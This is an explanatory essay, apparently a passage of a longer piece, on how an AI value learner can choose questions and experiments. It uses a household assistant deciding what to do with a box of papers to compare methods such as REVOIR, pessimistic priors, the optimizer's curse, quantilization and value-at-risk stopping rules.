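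The theorem can also fail when other people react to the agent learning something, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. An owner who hears the question might take the box away, leaving the assistant without the options that the second step relies on. An agent that keeps a set of priors instead of one also loses the guarantee.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the average outcome, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. A particular answer can still lead to a worse outcome, as when a forgetful owner says "no" and the assistant shreds the tax records.

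When software generates new options after each answer, guaranteeing that the answer helps on average requires an extra condition. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that prompts a language model for possible actions after each answer, so the new list may omit the action that looked best before. They prove that the answer still helps on average if its expected benefit exceeds the expected loss from failing to generate a good action. Generating more candidates reduces that loss.

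The assistant can learn what the owner wants, but the owner may not have decided yet. London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for people who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so they can divide it in a way that suits both. Ignoring the time it takes, such reflection has positive expected utility if it might split an option into versions of unequal value and the person does not expect it to make the option look better or worse on average. Similarly, a question about the box could help the owner notice that keeping scans would work as well as keeping the papers.

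### Asking about the papers or reading them

E2, in which the assistant reads ten sheets and shows them to the owner, also raises the expected result from 0 to 10. It does no better than E1 because telling T from P doesn't change the decision.

Suppose asking takes a little of the owner's time, a loss of 1 under every model. Reading the papers causes no loss under T and R, but it causes a loss of 40 under P, where the owner wanted nobody to see them. Since P has a probability of 0.1, the expected loss from reading is 4.

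| | E1, ask | E2, read and show |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.88 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Value of information | 10 | 10 |
| Cost under T / R / P | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 40 |
| Expected cost | 1 | 4 |
| Net value | 9 | 6 |

The assistant should ask, although it would learn more by reading. Reading would be better only if the probability of P were below 2.5%, and at 25% its drawbacks would equal its benefits.

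This ranking also depends on the answer model. The forgetful owner says no 90% of the time under T and P and 20% of the time under R. After a no, the probability of R is 8.7%, just low enough for shredding to be best, but shredding has an expected utility of only 0.4. After a yes, filing is worth 6.2. The value of asking falls from 10 to 2.2, or 1.2 after the cost of the question. If seeing the papers reminds the owner what they are, E2 still has a net value of 6 and is now the better experiment. Before reading anything, the assistant should look for a question that relies less on memory, such as where the owner keeps last year's tax records.

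*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the test with the most information gain can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the best test's value. The proof uses a fair bit that hardly matters and a biased bit that matters a lot. In the box example, suppose the owner is equally likely to prefer blue or green folders, and a wrong guess carries a loss of 0.01. There is also a 10% chance that the box contains a passport, and a wrong guess about that carries a loss of 1. Asking about the folders provides 1 bit and reduces the expected loss by 0.005, while asking about the passport provides only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, which is 20 times as much.

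### REVOIR

Many assistants ask questions until they are confident enough, whatever is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that such confidence thresholds need tuning for each task. They instead weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues follow the same principle in their assistant, REVOIR, and also account for corrections.

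They set this up as an assistance game, in which the shared reward is the value of the final result under the user's intent minus the cost of the messages and actions along the way. At each turn, REVOIR works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about the user's intent, five in the question-answering tests. It scores how well each one fits the conversation so far, and the scores become weights that add up to one.
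2. The model proposes an action and estimates its reward under each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus the cost of the action, is the value of acting now.
3. The model also proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis, updates the weights, and estimates the reward of the action it would then take. The average of these rewards, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
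4. REVOIR asks its best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected reward after the answer, so one has to subtract the reward of acting now to get the quantity defined above. In the question-answering tests, a message has no penalty up to the user's word limit, after which the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

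If the user can correct a wrong action, REVOIR includes the expected reward after a correction, minus the correction's cost, in the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis.

The same change can reverse the decision about the box. Suppose the shredder holds papers for a day before cutting them, and an owner who needs them will notice and stop it. The assistant then files the papers, but the trouble to the owner reduces the value of the outcome by 3. Shredding first is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1, slightly more than the 9 for asking. But if the owner has even a 1% chance of failing to notice, its value drops to about 8.8, and asking is better again.

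### Fewer questions, similar answers

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has one answer for the 1947 film and another for the 1994 remake. They compared it with an otherwise identical version that maximises expected information gain. With a small language model, the highest word limits and no corrections allowed, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.55 out of 1 for correctness. The information-gain version asked 9.1 and scored 0.54. Answering without any questions scored 0.49. Choosing questions by their value instead of their information gain therefore saved the user much effort but made little difference to the quality of the answers.

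When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked only 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, so total effort fell. Under the tightest word limits, it also asked fewer questions, but the corrections raised total effort slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

The household test used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. The ranges below cover two groups of simulated users, those whose profiles the methods had seen and those whose profiles were new.

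| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 50–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Told every preference in advance | 66% | 0 |

With example profiles, REVOIR satisfied a share of preferences 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned policy did, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Its 56% for new users is a better estimate of how it would do with a stranger than its 59%, which comes from users whose own profiles could be among the examples. The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005, so it does not explain why REVOIR asked so few.

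How REVOIR represented its hypotheses mattered at least as much as how it decided when to ask. The results in the table come from a version that estimates the probability of each preference separately. Another version treated each complete set of preferences as one hypothesis. Without example profiles, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, about the same as a language model with ordinary prompting. A question's value depends on which hypotheses it can separate, and a few guesses at someone's complete breakfast preferences will probably all be wrong.

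All the users in these tests were language models. ADAPT's simulated user answers from a fixed list of preferences and stays consistent, which makes questions more valuable than they would be with a forgetful person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a less cooperative simulated user in the question-answering test, one that gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly" a fifth of the time, and REVOIR kept most of its advantage. They then had nine people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user's verdict matched theirs in 72 of 89 cases, but it was sometimes too strict: people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. However, reading a transcript is easier than answering questions about what you want, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

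Simulated users can give misleading results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with real people on the same tasks and found that they were more polite and asked more questions. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people in which many simulators were so forgiving that they created an "easy mode". *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user favour one agent, which changed the scores and rankings, but three existing sets of checks failed to detect the bias. REVOIR's reduction in questions is probably more reliable than its exact satisfaction rates, since every method in the household test faced the same kind of user.

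### When people ask and when they act

People make similar trade-offs when someone's request is unclear. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) explain these choices in *Act or Clarify* by expected regret, the amount a person loses, on average, by taking the best available action now instead of learning everything first. This equals the value of perfect information. For the box it is 10, because under each model, leaving the papers alone is worth 10 less than the best action.

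In the first experiment, 125 participants answered questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one kind of drink or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had four or eight drinks, and the customer was either almost certain to want a particular kind of drink or equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink. With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, and participants who were unsure tended to list everything.

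The researchers' model explains this pattern. Naming the right kind of drink is worth 1 and naming the wrong kind is worth 0. Reciting the full list lowers an answer's value by an estimated 0.32 when the list is long and 0.11 when it is short. With a short list, reciting everything is the best answer whether or not the bartender is sure, so the expected regret is 0.11 either way. With a long list, the expected regret is 0.32 for an unsure bartender, who would otherwise recite everything, but only about 0.17 for one who is fairly sure and can name just the likelier kind. Using these expected regrets, the model gives the unsure bartender about a 62% chance of asking with a long list, the fairly sure one 49%, and both 44% with a short list.

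In the second experiment, 120 participants responded to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Mistakes could be trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to choose each response. Ratings for asking rose by 20 points when there was a second possibility, but a third made no difference. Ratings for acting without asking fell by 26 points with the second possibility and by another 8 with the third. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people first use a rough threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare the possible actions.

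Serious consequences raised the ratings for asking by only 4.5 points. That average includes scenarios with a single possibility, where there was nothing to ask, but it still suggests that people respond less to the stakes than a calculation of expected regret would justify. The scenarios were imaginary, so participants faced no real consequences. The researchers fitted their model only to the first experiment. They point out that there is no obvious common scale for comparing a long-winded answer with an irreversible mistake, and that they did not vary the cost of asking.

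### Choosing questions without a prior

Every calculation of value so far has used a prior. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) presents a way to choose questions without one. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities and earns a reward. Regan and Boutilier assume the agent knows only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and its regret is how far it falls short of the best policy under the true rewards. The agent finds the largest regret each policy could have within the bounds, then picks the policy for which this is smallest.

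The same rule works for the box if the assistant lists the three models but gives them no probabilities. Each entry below is the best action's utility under that model, +10, minus the given action's utility.

| Action | Regret under T | Regret under R | Regret under P | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shred unread | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| File by subject | 8 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave boxed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

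Leaving the box alone limits regret to 10, whatever the probabilities of the models. If the owner then answers E1 truthfully, the worst-case regret falls to 0, because one action is best under every remaining model.

In Regan and Boutilier's method, the agent asks whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current bounds, so either answer halves the range. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so the agent can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. To decide which reward to ask about, the agent looks at the policy it would choose now and the policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case. It picks a reward that has a wide range and that at least one of these two policies would collect often. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the worst-case regret, so the agent doesn't ask about it, however uncertain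 it is.

The most useful questions concerned a small part of what the agent didn't know. In randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a policy with no possible regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By then the agent had removed only about a third of the total width of the ranges. Always asking about the reward with the widest range removed 84% of the width but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the agent had asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

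These figures assume that every answer is correct. A single wrong answer moves a bound past the true reward, and no later question about that reward can correct the error. Regan and Boutilier allow for "I'm not sure" but leave wrong answers to future work. Their method also doesn't account for how uncomfortable a question is to answer, so it cannot weigh an embarrassing question against a harmless one. Nor does it use probabilities, so a very unlikely model influences the choice as much as the most likely one.

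### Questions that only help together

REVOIR calculates the value of a question as if it had to act immediately after the answer. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call this myopic because it assumes that the agent will run only one more test. Analysts and designers use myopic calculations because evaluating every possible sequence of tests is intractable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this myopia as a limitation of their own method.

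The problem arises once the answers are unreliable. Suppose the assistant has ruled out P, so T has a probability of two thirds and R one third. Filing is then the best action, with an expected utility of 4.67. The assistant can ask the owner, the owner's partner, or both whether anyone needs the papers. Each is as forgetful as the owner was above, and they forget independently.

After one no, the probability of R falls to 0.1, but filing is still best, at 2.8 against −1 for shredding. Filing is also best after a yes. A single question therefore never changes what the assistant does, so its value is 0, and an assistant that looks only one step ahead would never ask it at a cost of 1. After two noes, however, the probability of R is 0.024, and shredding is best, at 7.3 against 2.2 for filing. Together, the two questions raise the expected utility by 2.85 before costs. The assistant needs the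 second one only if the first answer is no, which happens two thirds of the time, so the expected cost is 1.67 and the net gain is about 1.2.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information does not always show diminishing returns, because an agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its action. Chen and Waggoner call pieces of information complements when each is more valuable alongside the others. In an extreme case, an owner wants to keep two letters only if the same person wrote both, so one signature is useless without the other, even if it is legible. Barometer readings and cloudy skies tend to be substitutes, because a commuter who knows one learns less about the chance of rain from the other.

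Chen and Waggoner show that when observations are substitutes, efficient methods can find a set worth at least 63% as much as the best one the budget allows. When observations are complements, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without checking exponentially many combinations. Heckerman and colleagues avoid some of this checking by using the statistical behaviour of large samples to estimate the combined value of many tests.

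With only ten candidate questions, an assistant could also score all 45 pairs and find the two questions about the box. But higher stakes require more answers that agree. If losing the records scored −10,000 instead of −100, shredding would become the best action only after five independent "no" answers. Any four of those questions together would have a value of 0, so a search over pairs would find no pair worth asking.

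## How can the cost be bounded when it depends on the values in dispute?

Asking the owner about the papers (E1) had a net value of 9, and reading ten sheets and showing them to the owner (E2) had a net value of 6. Both figures use a probability of 0.1 for P, the model under which the papers are private. That probability is a guess, and the whole cost of E2 depends on it.

Dearnaley's pessimistic way of costing an experiment, in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, works as follows:

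1. Work out what the experiment would cost under every plausible model the agent has thought of.
2. Weight these costs by the models' probabilities, updated on the evidence so far.
3. Because the starting probabilities were only informed guesses, keep a whole range of them, a set of priors, and update every one by Bayes' rule.
4. Judge the experiment by whichever updated probabilities make it look worst.
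5. Run it only if the knowledge is likely to be worth more than that cost.

In the box example, suppose the assistant knows only that the prior of P is between 0.05 and 0.4, and that T is always twice as probable as R. Reading the papers costs 40 under P and nothing otherwise, so E2's expected cost ranges from 2 to 16. The information is worth at most 10, so E2 loses 6 when the prior of P is 0.4, and it fails. E1 costs 1 under every model, so its cost doesn't depend on the prior. Its net value is 9 over most of the range, but falls to about 7.6 when the prior of P is 0.05, because filing the papers without asking would then already be worth 1.4.

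The worst prior depends on the experiment. If an experiment were harmful under R instead, the assistant would judge it with P at 0.05, the value that makes R most probable.

Evidence can narrow the range of probabilities. Suppose the owner has left the box open in a hall where visitors pass, which is four times as likely if the papers are not private. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are private falls from between 0.05 and 0.4 to between about 0.013 and 0.14. E2 now costs at most 5.7 on average and passes, although E1 still does better at the pessimistic end. Dearnaley expects that, in general, neither the starting guess nor the pessimism will matter much after a few informative results.

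### The optimizer's curse

The procedure treats the cost under each model as known, but the 40 for reading private papers is an estimate too. An agent that picks the lowest of many estimates will tend to pick one that is too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Suppose 100 possible experiments each cost 5, and the errors in the agent's cost estimates are independent and normally distributed, average zero, and have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the experiment with the lowest estimate appears to cost 5 − 2.5 × 2 = 0 but still costs 5. The effect occurs even with few options. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking of three equally good options appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The effect weakens as the true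 values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper confirms, because a clearly better option tends to be chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate.

The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true cost and combine it with a prior. If true costs are spread around an average m with standard deviation s, and the estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, then

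corrected cost = m + s² / (s² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

The agent then ranks experiments by their corrected costs. If every experiment truly costs 5, s is 0 and the formula corrects every estimate to 5. If true costs vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 100 estimates will average about −0.6, and the formula corrects it to 3.9.

The correction can also change which experiment is the better choice. With the same prior, one experiment has an estimated cost of 3 and a standard error of 0.5, while another has an estimated cost of 1 and a standard error of 4. Their corrected costs are 3.4 and 4.8. The first experiment is the better choice despite its higher estimate, because the agent knows much more about it. This matters for value learning, where an agent is likely to make its largest errors about the harms it understands least.

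The agent can estimate m and s from the batch itself, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a retrospective on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach, as did a similar article a year later. In the example where every experiment costs 5, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 2, which errors alone would produce, so the agent could infer that the true costs hardly differ. With few estimates, it may get s wrong. An agent that believed s was 2 when it was 1 would correct the −0.6 to 2.2 instead of 3.9. Mudd and colleagues (2025) deal with the same bias on platforms where companies run many online experiments and use the same data to choose a winner and to measure it. They give each experiment its own degree of correction, which makes the result less sensitive to the prior.

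In a later post, *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning*, Dearnaley suggests a rougher rule that needs no prior on the costs. The agent subtracts a safety margin from each option's estimated utility, or equivalently adds it to each cost. The margin is two standard deviations for about 40 options and five for about 200,000. The count should include only options that might plausibly be the best. To find them, the agent draws error bars around all the estimates, counts how many overlap with the top option's, calculates the smaller margin for that number, and repeats. A rough count is enough because the margin grows slowly with the number of options.

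Both corrections assume the errors are largely independent. If all 100 estimates depend on the same mistaken idea of what the owner considers private, picking the lowest adds little further bias, but all the estimates share that error and comparing them won't reveal it.

### How pessimistic should the agent be?

Dearnaley notes that his procedure resembles infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent plans as if an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, will choose the worst probabilities in its set. He thinks Murphy is too hostile, because acting on a wrong model is like acting partly at random, and random action pushes the world towards a disordered state, which is usually bad but seldom the worst possible. Someone who guesses every answer on a five-way multiple-choice test scores about 20%. To score 0% reliably, a person has to know the answers and avoid them. So an agent should expect its mistakes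 to move results towards what random action would produce, even when that is an improvement. His example is a minefield, which randomly thrown grenades would make safer to cross. Dearnaley calls this version "Entropic-Bayesianism" and supports it with examples, not a theorem. In a well-kept home the two kinds of pessimism mostly coincide, because disorder there is almost always a loss.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty in which people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares argues that this is just ordinary uncertainty in a reasoner with limited time and knowledge, and that it needs no decision rule of its own. He objects to the rule of maximising the minimum expected utility over a set of priors for several reasons.

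One complaint is that the rule doesn't produce caution. In Soares's Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes, each with two drawers, and can't assign a probability to which box it is. In the worse box, drawer B always pays $2, while drawer A loses $1,000 99% of the time but has a slightly higher average payoff. (Its rare prize would have to exceed $99,200.) Under the rule, the player assumes the worse box and opens drawer A, because the rule assumes the worst only about which box it is and then maximizes the average payoff. Soares would instead build caution into the utilities, giving the $1,000 loss a much lower utility if it would be ruinous.

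He also complains that the rule can make an agent refuse almost anything. Suppose a tennis match is over and an agent treats each player's chance of having won as "either 0 or 1, no telling which". The agent would refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one, because in the worst case that player lost.

The disagreement affects whether to run E2. An assistant that followed Soares would average over its uncertainty about the prior. If every value of P from 0.05 to 0.4 seems equally likely, the average is 0.225 and reading costs 9, so E2 has a net value of 1 and is worth running if there is nothing better. A pessimistic assistant puts the net value at −6 and leaves the box alone. Both assistants prefer E1 when they can ask.

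Replying in *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning*, Dearnaley accepts that for a single bet, a vague probability and a precise one with the same average should lead to the same decision. But when an agent chooses among many options, those that depend on vague probabilities are more likely to look good by mistake. This is the optimizer's curse again, which Dearnaley calls a second-order effect. It justifies more pessimism as the list of experiments grows, but gives little support for rejecting E2 when the only alternative is to do nothing. In that case, the case for pessimism depends on his earlier argument that mistaken beliefs usually make things worse.

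Some positions fall between these two. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* defends the concept as real but finds serious problems with the rule of always avoiding the worst case. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses a more permissive principle, maximality, which rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. E1 is better than E2 for every value of P above 0.025, so maximality rules out E2 whenever the assistant can ask. If the assistant can't ask, E2 is better than leaving the box alone under some of the priors and worse under others. Maximality then permits either, which avoids a ban on experiments but leaves the assistant without a decision.

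Worst-case reasoning does forbid every experiment if the set of priors is wide enough. An assistant can imagine a model under which even E1 does great harm, such as a loss of 1,000. If the set includes a prior that gives this model a probability of 1%, the expected loss from asking the question is about 11 at the pessimistic end, which is more than the answer is worth. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because the box might contain a court summons with a deadline tomorrow. With enough such models, every option looks terrible and the rule no longer helps the assistant choose. More evidence may not help, because Bayes' rule doesn't change probabilities of 0 and 1. A set that runs from 0 to 1 therefore stays that wide unless a result rules a model out altogether.

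The set therefore has to exclude some models. Dearnaley counts only plausible models and uses Occam's razor to dismiss contrived ones. This keeps E1 available, but the decision then depends on what the designers count as plausible, and the calculation omits models that nobody has thought of. An agent with a mentor can instead hand over a decision that it is too pessimistic to make.

### Does averaging over models protect the right one?

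Abram Demski doubts that assigning probabilities to value models, pessimistically or not, gives enough protection. The title of his post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it. He asks why it would be safe to optimise hard for an average of several value models if it is unsafe to do so for one roughly correct model, since the average is also only roughly correct.

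Probabilities encourage an agent to hedge, but Demski considers the incentive weak. Suppose every model scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An outcome worth 0 under the true model and 1 under all the others has a weighted average of 0.6, which beats the 0.4 for an outcome worth 1 under the true model and 0 under the rest. In the worst case, the true model therefore needs a weight of more than one half to be guaranteed any influence. In the box, the same problem arises when P is 0.05. Filing is then the best the assistant can do without asking, even though it is worth −60 if the papers are private.

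Armstrong, whose work Demski was answering, replied that the one-half threshold applies only if utility rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. If a model assigns a steep loss to anything that destroys something essential, it can affect the decision at a much lower weight. R's −100 for lost records is such a loss. Demski agreed that information about such losses helps but was not sure it could solve the whole problem.

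His other objection applies directly to the correction for the optimizer's curse. The correction stops an agent from being disappointed on average according to its own prior. If the prior is wrong, the agent's estimates can stay too optimistic even as results come in, because Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration unless the true model is among the candidates. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically moving them up or down. Even calibration helps little in extreme cases, which the agent has rarely or never seen. Demski concludes that knowing more about values justifies optimizing harder, but only up to a point, and he finds quantilization appealing because it works this way.

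### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor's quantilization (2016) limits harm without assigning any probability to the value models. It starts from a base distribution γ that the designers trust, which lists possible actions and the probability of each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them. The agent ranks the actions by its own estimate of their utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of them at random. With this weighting and q at 0.1, the agent picks from the tenth of a person's likely behavior that it rates highest.

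The bound on cost takes three steps to prove. Let c(a) be the true cost of action a, which the agent doesn't know.

1. An action in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and every other action has a probability of 0. So the agent picks a with probability at most γ(a) / q.
2. If costs are never negative, then sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (γ(a) / q) × c(a).
3. The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from γ directly.

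The proof works for any c, so the bound holds under every value model at once. This makes it well suited to costs that depend on the values in dispute.

In the box example, γ is what experienced house clearers do with an unmarked box. Suppose 2% of them read the papers and the rest do nothing that costs the owner under P. The expected cost under P is then 0.02 × 40 = 0.8. If the assistant wrongly ranks reading as the best action and is a maximiser, it will read the papers every time, at a cost of 40. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 samples from the top tenth, which includes all of that 2%, so it reads the papers 20% of the time. Its expected cost is 8, exactly ten times the base cost, and it doesn't need to know how probable P is.

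*Explained Simply* summarises Taylor's theorem that quantilizing gives the best possible guarantee if all you know about the cost function is a limit on the base distribution's expected cost. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, its expected cost can exceed the bound, because the cost function may place all the harm on that action. *When to use quantilization* says the same problem affects agents that maximise utility minus a penalty for unusual actions. They still choose one fixed action, and the penalty doesn't limit that action's hidden cost. *Explained Simply* also describes a simpler method that is almost as good, in which you draw N actions from γ and take the best. This makes no action more than N times as likely as it is under γ, so the expected cost is at most N times the base cost.

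The bound becomes weak in several situations:

- **The useful action is rare.** If only one house clearer in 10,000 would think of a clever, harmless question, the agent needs a q of about 1 in 10,000 to ask it reliably, and the bound allows 10,000 times the base cost.
- **The base distribution contains rare disasters.** A chance of one in a million can become one in 1,000 when q is 0.001.
- **The agent chooses one step at a time.** Over ten steps, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as people would. Drawing a complete ten-step plan keeps the factor at 10. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.
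- **Costs can be negative.** If half of what people do causes a loss of 10 and the other half a gain of 10, the base cost is 0, yet a quantilizer might draw only from the harmful half. When hidden gains and losses have no limit, *When to use quantilization* concludes, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

The main difficulty for a value learner is that useful actions are rare. Good experiments are often things people don't ordinarily do, such as offering a patient a carefully mismatched pair of doctors, so a distribution of ordinary behaviour gives them little weight. The designers could instead use a distribution of questions that careful interviewers ask, but they would then have to trust, perhaps with little evidence, that those questions are rarely harmful.

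### Stopping when the risk is low enough

An agent also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use value-at-risk, a measure from finance of the loss an agent will exceed only, say, 5% of the time. Their robot learns a task from demonstrations, and the loss is its policy's regret under the person's true reward function.

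The robot draws many reward functions from its posterior and adopts the policy that would be best under the most probable one. For each possible starting situation, it calculates how much this policy would lose under each sampled reward function. The 95th percentile of these losses, with a margin for sampling error, is the value-at-risk for that situation. The robot asks for a demonstration in the situation with the highest value-at-risk, updates its posterior and repeats the process. It stops when the highest value-at-risk is below a limit that the designers set. If they set the limit at 5%, the policy's return is very probably within 5% of the best possible when the robot stops.

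In one test, the robot learned to put a vase in the centre of a table without setting it down on any of four other objects. In another, it learned to put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. Over 100 trials, the robot's errors were smaller on average when it asked about the arrangements with the highest risk than when it asked about random ones. The 95% bound stayed above the actual worst error and tightened with each demonstration. In a simulated grid with a barrier, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as asking by risk to bring the worst loss close to zero. When the robot instead asked people to criticise its behaviour, it learned slightly less per question with the risk-based method than with one based on information gain, but it chose each question in about 0.01 seconds instead of more than 14 minutes.

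The demonstrations in the table-setting tests came from a program with a known reward function. The bound's accuracy in those tests is weak evidence of its accuracy for people whose errors don't fit the answer model, because the bound is computed from a posterior that relies on that model.

The rule also doesn't cover the burden of the questions themselves. It limits only the harm from acting on what the robot has learned, so a robot could satisfy it while asking any number of intrusive questions. A value learner would need to combine the rule with a limit on the experiments.

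A percentile also ignores the size of any loss beyond it. Suppose the assistant has become 97% sure that the papers are records and gives the remaining 3% to P. Filing them has a regret of 0 under R and 70 under P. The 95th percentile of the loss is 0, so the assistant stops asking and files them. If the regret under P were 7,000, the 95th percentile would still be 0, although the expected loss would be 210. The 99th percentile would be 7,000, so an assistant using it would keep asking. Raising the percentile to 100 turns the rule into worst-case reasoning, which *Quantile Maximization* treats as one end of a single family of rules.

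### Average cost and worst-case cost

These methods limit different things, so the same experiment can have a low figure on one and a high figure on another. The table compares the methods to help with reading the papers.

| Method | What it limits | What the agent must trust | Figure for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, P at 0.1 | Average cost | The prior | 4 |
| Set of priors, P from 0.05 to 0.4 | Average cost under the worst prior | The range | 16 |
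| Quantilizer, q at 0.1 | Average cost under each model | The base distribution | 8 under P |
| 95th percentile, P at 0.1 | Cost exceeded at most 5% of the time | The prior | 40 |
| Cap on every model | Largest cost under any listed model | The list of models | 40 |

The first three rows are averages, even the one that uses the worst prior in the set, and no owner bears a cost of 4. If assistants ran E2 in 1,000 homes and P held in a tenth of them, the total cost would be 4,000, and 100 owners would bear all of it at 40 each. An average is a reasonable guide for a company that can compensate those owners, but it is less useful to a single owner whose letters the assistant has already read.

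A cap limits the possible cost in each home. A cap of 5 allows E1 and blocks E2, however improbable P becomes. But under a cap, evidence against a model makes no difference unless it rules the model out. The cap would still block E2 after the owner had left the box open for visitors to see, even though the expected cost of reading might then be as low as 0.5.

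## Can an agent learn about harmful outcomes without causing them?

Reading the owner's papers (E2) would show the assistant which value model is right, but if the papers are private, reading them is the harm the assistant wants to avoid. In a third experiment (E3), the assistant can instead ask, "Would you want me to read and sort these?" An owner who sees the papers as clutter (T) says not to bother, one who needs the records (R) says yes, and one who wants them kept private (P) says to leave them alone. If the owner answers accurately, E3 distinguishes all three models.

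| | E1, ask if needed | E2, read and show | E3, ask about reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.88 bits | 1.30 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Value of information | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost under T / R / P | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 40 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Net value | 9 | 6 | 9 |

E3 provides all the information that reading does but costs only as much as a question, so a cap of 5 on costs allows it. Its net value is no higher than E1's because the assistant would shred the papers unread under both T and P. E3 becomes more valuable than E1 if the shredder breaks and the assistant can only put the papers in an open recycling bin, which is worth +10 under T, −100 under R and −60 under P, since neighbours could read them. After a "no" to E1, using the bin is worth 6/7 × 10 − 1/7 × 60 = 0, the same as leaving the box alone. Before costs, E1 is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and E3 is worth 0.6 × 10 +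 0.3 × 10 = 9. Subtracting the cost of the question leaves 2 for E1 and 8 for E3.

When an outcome is hard to describe in words, an agent can show it to people in a simulation, ask them to compare reward functions by the behaviour they produce in a safe environment, or leave things unchanged until someone gives permission.

### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It creates examples of behaviour that never happened and asks a person to judge them:

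1. Record how the environment responds to actions, and train a simulator on the recordings. The simulator predicts which state will follow each action.
2. Search the simulator for a trajectory that would be informative to ask about.
3. Have the person label each step of it as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train four neural networks to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, and the networks' average prediction gives the reward model.
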